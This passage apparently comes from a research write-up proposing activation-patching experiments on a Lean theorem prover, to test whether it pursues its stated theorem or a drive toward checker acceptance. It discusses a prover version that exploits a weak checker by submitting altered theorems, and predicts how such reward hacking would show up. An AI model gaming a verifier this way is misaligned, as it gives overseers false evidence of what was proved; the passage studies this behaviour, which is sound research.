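Such an experiment would keep the prompt fixed and change only the network's internal record of the theorem. It would suit a prover that writes whole proofs, because one that works tactic by tactic gets a new proof state from Lean after every step, and that state would still come from the original theorem, T.

The experimenter would choose two theorems, T and T′, that the prover can usually prove, such that a proof of one doesn't work for the other. With T in the prompt, the experimenter would patch in activations recorded from a run on T′. The prover would write only the body of the proof, because copying out the statement first would put T back into its own text. Lean could then check the proof against both theorems.

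The size of the patch matters. If the two prompts have the same length and the experimenter replaces every activation computed from the prompt, then

$$M(T)\big[\text{all prompt activations} \leftarrow T'\big] = M(T'),$$

where M(T) is the prover's output on T. The network then has no access to T at all, so the experiment is just a slower way of typing in T′. But if the patch is too small, the network can recover T from the rest of the prompt. The informative cases are in between, such as a patch to a few attention heads that changes which theorem the network works on and leaves the text of T readable.

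One useful control would be to patch in activations from another run on T, which shouldn't change the theorem. Mini and colleagues ran a similar test by patching in activations from another maze. The patch changed the agent's preferred move in 11 percent of mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both, and in 40 percent when it was not. Another useful control would be a random edit of the same size.

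The second half of the experiment would offer the prover a weak checker, one that accepts any valid proof even if the theorem has changed. A good subject would be a prover that already exploits such a gap, like the affected version of LongCat-Flash-Prover. The experimenter would need a separate edit that weakens the drive toward acceptance, if the network has one. In their simplest forms, the three readings predict different results:

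| | After editing the target from T to T′ | With the weak checker, after the same edit | After weakening any drive toward acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting reading | Proves T′ and stops | Proves T′, even if an easier theorem would pass | Still tries to prove its target |
| Fixed-drive reading (acceptance) | Returns to T if it can tell that the checker requires T | Submits whatever is easiest to get accepted | Stops exploiting the checker, and may stop trying to prove anything |
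| Heuristics reading | Proves T or T′, or mixes steps from both | Keeps any learned habit of altering theorems | There is no such drive to find |

The second column is the most useful for telling the first two readings apart. If a prover kept exploiting the checker in the same way, whichever theorem the experimenter had written into the prover, it would be hard to describe it as pursuing that theorem for its own sake. The prover might still be acting from habit, and telling it that the checker had become strict would help show whether it was.

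The third column would be the hardest to test. An experimenter might look for the drive by comparing activations when the prompt describes a strict checker and when it describes a weak one. But this comparison could easily find the network's information about the checker instead, much as the cheese channels held information about the cheese. Editing that information might stop the cheating only because the prover now treated the checker as strict. A better sign of a weakened drive would be that the prover could still correctly predict that an altered theorem would pass, but no longer submitted one.

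A failed edit would show very little, since in OpenVLA the target could be read from a layer where changing it hardly helped. If editing only the target worked, that would show that the prover has an internal record of its theorem and uses it. The retargeting reading requires such a record, but a prover that treats the theorem as a means to acceptance would need one too, so the experiment also needs the weak checker to distinguish the two.
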